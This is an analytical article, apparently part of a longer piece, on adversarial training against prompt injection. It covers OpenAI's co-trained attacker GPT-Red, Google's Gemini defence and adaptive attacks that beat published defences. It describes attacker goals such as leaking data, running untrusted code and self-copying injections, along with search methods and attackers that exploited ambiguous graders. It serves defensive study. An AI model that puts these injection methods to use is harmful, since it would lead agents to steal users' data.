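1. The training program draws a task, which consists of a conversation, a set of files and a defender to attack.
2. It chooses where the attacker may write, usually in the output of one tool, and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak data. It also shows the attacker a little of the context, typically the user's latest message.
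3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, sees how it responds and revises them. It then submits one final attack, and the program discards the practice attempts.
4. Programs and judge models check that the attack keeps to the rules. An invalid attack scores zero.
5. The program inserts the attack at the chosen place, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender earns one for finishing the user's original task.
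7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender's reward serves the same purpose as the benign seeds in Self-RedTeam, because a defender that abandons its task whenever something looks suspicious receives no reward.

The practice attempts in step 3 give the attacker something like a Go program's search. OpenAI's researchers tested the value of such attempts with a frozen attacker, comparing independent attempts with the same number of sequential ones, in which the attacker could use earlier results. The sequential attempts succeeded more often, and their advantage grew with the number of queries. The attacker often also sees the probabilities the defender gave each word, which many outside attackers would not see.

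### Learning attackers and frozen ones

Before the full run, the researchers used a smaller GPT-5 model to compare three attackers on direct injections. The first was frozen and wrote attacks from instructions alone. The second was also frozen but could query the defender and revise its drafts. The third learned throughout the run. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests.

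This is good evidence for training the attacker, but it does not isolate the effect of co-training, because neither frozen attacker had been trained to attack. An attacker first trained to full strength against a fixed defender might have done as well. The result also differs from that of Paulus and colleagues, whose defender became nearly as safe on one test when its attacker never learned to succeed. OpenAI's run may have been long enough for an untrained attacker to run out of new attacks, though the two projects also used different models and kinds of attack.

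During co-training, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a strategy, and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacks started simple and became more elaborate. The researchers also tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against almost every version of the defender, including the early ones, so the attacker wasn't just cycling through the same strategies.

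### One defender or several

OpenAI also tried training only the attacker. It became good at beating the defender it had trained against, but did worse against other defenders and was more likely to settle on a few strategies. The company gives no figures, but the result agrees with what Liu and colleagues found when they compared frozen and learning defenders.

In preliminary runs, an attacker co-trained against a single defender still often ended up with one narrow class of attack, as Tava's did. The researchers then added more defenders that were highly robust to different attacks, so that no single trick would beat them all.

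To show the effect, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders and replayed the attacks it found for each one against the other eight. Many attacks failed to transfer, which suggests the attacker had learned to probe each defender for its own weaknesses.

All nine defenders were frozen, however, so this result concerns the use of many opponents and doesn't show whether they should be learning. The setup is closer to PSRO's populations of past policies than to co-training. Failure to transfer is also weak evidence of variety. In Go, each new ring attack beat a victim that could defeat the previous attack, yet all were versions of the same idea. A count of distinct tactics, like the one Liu and colleagues made, would be more convincing.

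### Results against people and against newer models

OpenAI kept scenarios from a 2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection out of GPT-Red's training and used them to test it. According to the company's announcement, also titled *GPT-Red*, the attacker found a working attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) succeeded in 13%.

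Training explains only part of that gap. GPT-5.5, with no special training, did about as well as the human attackers when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could query the defender. GPT-Red did better still. On a separate set of ten data-theft tasks, GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easy ones but stalled on the harder ones.

People did far better in a competition that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran for *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On a subset of the challenges, the team's automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants 100%. The two results are compatible, because the 100% pools all participants' successes and the search method had not been trained as an attacker. OpenAI's researchers also caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red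 does not consider.

The next table shows how GPT-5.6 performed after training on GPT-Red's attacks. Where OpenAI distinguishes between the three GPT-5.6 models, the figures are for Sol, the largest.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Source of the attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect injections, competition scenarios | GPT-Red, with queries | 3.77% of attempts |
| Direct injections, held-out tasks | GPT-Red | 0.05% of attempts |
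| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Collection from a specialised attacker | 4.1% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | Fixed collection | None, after correcting one scoring error |
| Held-out strong attacks, datasets and a whole domain | Mostly GPT-Red | 11% to just under 50% |

The most striking change is in the third row, where GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of the attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The last row reports the most demanding test. OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area of use, and all tasks in which an agent writes software.

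The 3.77% cannot be compared directly with the 84% against GPT-5.1, because one counts attempts and the other counts scenarios in which any attack worked. As The Decoder, a technology news site, points out in *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, a rate of about 3.8% still lets a sizeable number through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be

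1 − (1 − 0.0377)ⁿ

which is 54% for 20 attempts and 98% for 100. The real chance is probably lower in many scenarios, because an agent that resists one attack is likely to resist similar ones. OpenAI's products also have safeguards around the model, which these tests leave out.

The smaller GPT-5.6 models resisted the indirect attacks slightly better than Sol, so a more capable model is evidently not always harder to attack. The attacks succeeded in 3.32% of attempts against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

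### How much of the gain came from co-training

GPT-5.6 trained on attacks that OpenAI generated after GPT-Red had finished learning, so it did not take part in co-training. In the terms used for Go, it trained against a frozen adversary. Co-training could have helped GPT-5.6 only by producing a better attacker.

The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% also spans several releases, and much else changed between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) allows a rough check because it reports several models' scores on the same collections of known attacks. Connectors link a model to services such as email and calendars, and function calling lets it use other software.

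| Attacks resisted | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search and function calling | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | – | 91.0% |

Nearly all the improvement on connectors came with GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's paper, that was the first production model trained with GPT-Red's predecessors, but according to the announcement, the first was GPT-5.3. If the announcement is right, other changes produced most of the gain on connectors. The largest improvement shown on search and function calling came between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, when OpenAI was training on attacks from increasingly strong predecessors and then from GPT-Red itself.

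Jailbreaks, in which users try to get harmful answers, offer another rough comparison. GPT-Red had less training on these, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted them about as well as GPT-5.5 did. If general progress between the two models had made GPT-5.6 Sol harder to manipulate, its jailbreak scores should have risen too. The similar scores make it more likely that targeted training explains the gains on injections, although OpenAI regards its jailbreak test as provisional.

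This evidence doesn't show whether any benefit comes from co-training the attacker or just from using a strong one. To find out, OpenAI would have to train two copies of the same model, one on GPT-Red's attacks and one on an equal number from an attacker trained against fixed defenders. OpenAI has not reported this experiment, or results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The small-scale comparison with frozen attackers remains the best controlled evidence.

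The split of compute between attacker and defender is equally unclear. In Go, attack took 18 times as much compute as defence. GPT-Red's training alone took as much as the whole reinforcement learning stage of a production model, which teaches many skills besides resisting attacks. GPT-Red therefore probably used far more compute than the production model did in practising against its attacks, but OpenAI publishes neither figure.

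Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for jailbreaks that work across many requests. That is about 29,000 GPU-days on Nvidia's A100 processor, more than the entire training of the mid-2022 KataGo network took on the slower V100.

### What "from scratch" means for a language model

Unlike the first Go adversary, which started from random weights, GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. GPT-5.5's training data presumably included a good deal of internet text about prompt injection, so GPT-Red started with some human knowledge of attacks.

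GPT-5.5 was also one of the defenders. The Go adversary that started from its victim's weights made no visible progress, but a language model probably has less to unlearn because it can follow an instruction to attack.

OpenAI's researchers did not have to write the individual attacks, but they made many decisions that the rules of Go make automatically:

| Part of training | What people supplied for GPT-Red | Counterpart in Go |
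|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Tasks converted from existing training data, and written sets of conflicting instructions | An empty board |
| Where the attacker can act | A region fixed in advance, such as one email or part of a web page | Any legal move |
| Goal | A particular harm, such as leaking data or running untrusted code | Winning |
| Valid attacks | Limits on format, length and access, with programs and judge models to enforce them | The rules of the game |
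| Score | Checks written for each kind of task, and rubrics for harmful answers | Points on the board |
| Opponents | A selection of past models with different strengths | A series of weaker networks |

Developers can save a lot of expert work by converting existing tasks into practice against attacks. Whenever they create tasks to teach a model a new skill, they can mark some of the text as open to tampering, so coverage grows with the range of skills the model learns. But someone still has to decide which text a real attacker could change. Marking too little leaves out realistic attacks, while marking too much trains the attacker to use access that nobody outside the company has.

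The checks also needed repeated attention. Some of OpenAI's attackers exploited ambiguous instructions, so the grader recorded violations when the defender had behaved reasonably. The company later improved the grading in its test tasks to remove such ambiguities. Nasr and colleagues had a similar problem with an attacker that raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, and they checked every successful attack by hand. These are the same kind of fault as the Go adversary's endless ko fights, but they are harder to spot when no exact rule defines a win.

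People also decide which harms to look for, even when the attacker finds the way to cause them. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some injections could spread by making an agent copy them into its own emails and files. The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS reports in *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) that the company found these injections by adding self-copying to the attacker's goals, and that it is now using that goal in training future models.

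### Training on a fixed collection: Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind instead trained Gemini 2.5 on a prepared collection of attacks. The company first generated varied conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email and had access to invented private data. It then used three automated methods to search for injections that made the model leak the data, and another method to generate thousands more from the successful examples.

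To produce a safe reply to each successful attack, the team added a warning to the prompt, let the model answer again, and kept the answer only if it completed the user's task and ignored the injection. Gemini 2.5 was trained on these pairs of attacks and replies, and with additional reinforcement learning. Software generated most of this collection, so it needed much less expert labour than Wu's Go positions, but the attackers were not trained alongside the model.

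The team first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts that contained attacks developed against Gemini 2.0 and used tools absent from the training collection. The attacks had succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and succeeded 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The team then used the search methods to develop new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the success rate of each method's best attack for stealing a passport number.

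| Tool and search method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email: branching search over rewordings | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email: rewriting with a critic's advice | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email: adding random text | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar: branching search over rewordings | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar: rewriting with a critic's advice | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar: adding random text | 98.6% | 0% |

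The training collection included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points on average, but very unevenly. Gemini 2.5 became almost immune to attacks that rely on random text, while one method that writes ordinary language still succeeded nearly every time with the calendar tool. That method found its attack with only 2,160 queries, far less effort than training a dedicated attacker. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated the model's robustness if they had stopped after replaying the old attacks.

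In the worst case, a warning not to reveal private information helped more than the training did. Adding it cut the calendar attack's success rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. On Gemini 2.0, which did not have the special training, the same warning had held the rate to 10.8%. Such a warning can also block sharing that the user intends, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it would work less well in more complicated tasks.

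Neither company reports a loss of general ability from this training, but victim 9 lost some of its strength at ordinary Go. Language models may have more capacity to learn a defence without losing other skills, or the companies may have mixed in enough ordinary training to prevent such a loss.

### Attackers that adapt to the defence

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using reinforcement learning, automated search, gradient methods or human attackers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

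Three of the defences worked by training a model on prepared attacks. Attacks on one of these, MetaSecAlign, succeeded 2% of the time in a standard fixed test and 96% of the time with an adaptive search. Against another, Circuit Breakers, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded every time. The attacker could read a description of the defence's method and had five tries per session, with 32 sessions for each example. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on compute, so their results show that the defences can fail but not how much they increase the compute an attack needs.

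They argue that training has produced meaningful robustness only when attacks are optimised inside the training loop, and then only against the kinds of attack in the loop. This favours a live attacker over a fixed collection of attacks, but the evidence comes from image classifiers. A program can calculate a damaging change to an image directly from the classifier's weights, so generating strong attacks at every training step takes little compute, whereas no equally reliable method exists for text.

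Data Sentinel, one of the twelve defences, is also evidence against a simple reading of that argument. Its developers trained this detector to withstand attacks optimised against it, but the adaptive attacker still got past it in every case. Training against an attacker does not help much if the attacker is too weak or tries too narrow a range of attacks.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 were partly adaptive, because GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attacks. But GPT-Red's weights had been trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In Go, the original cyclic adversary became a serious threat to KataGo's seeded network again only after further training against that network. The equivalent test would be to resume GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the target, which OpenAI's paper does not report doing.

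No other major laboratory appears to have published a comparable account of a large co-trained attacker. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which it describes as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on difficult requests from ordinary use and from human red-teamers. That comparison concerns harmful requests, so it gives little indication of how GPT-6 Astra handles instructions hidden in an email or a file.
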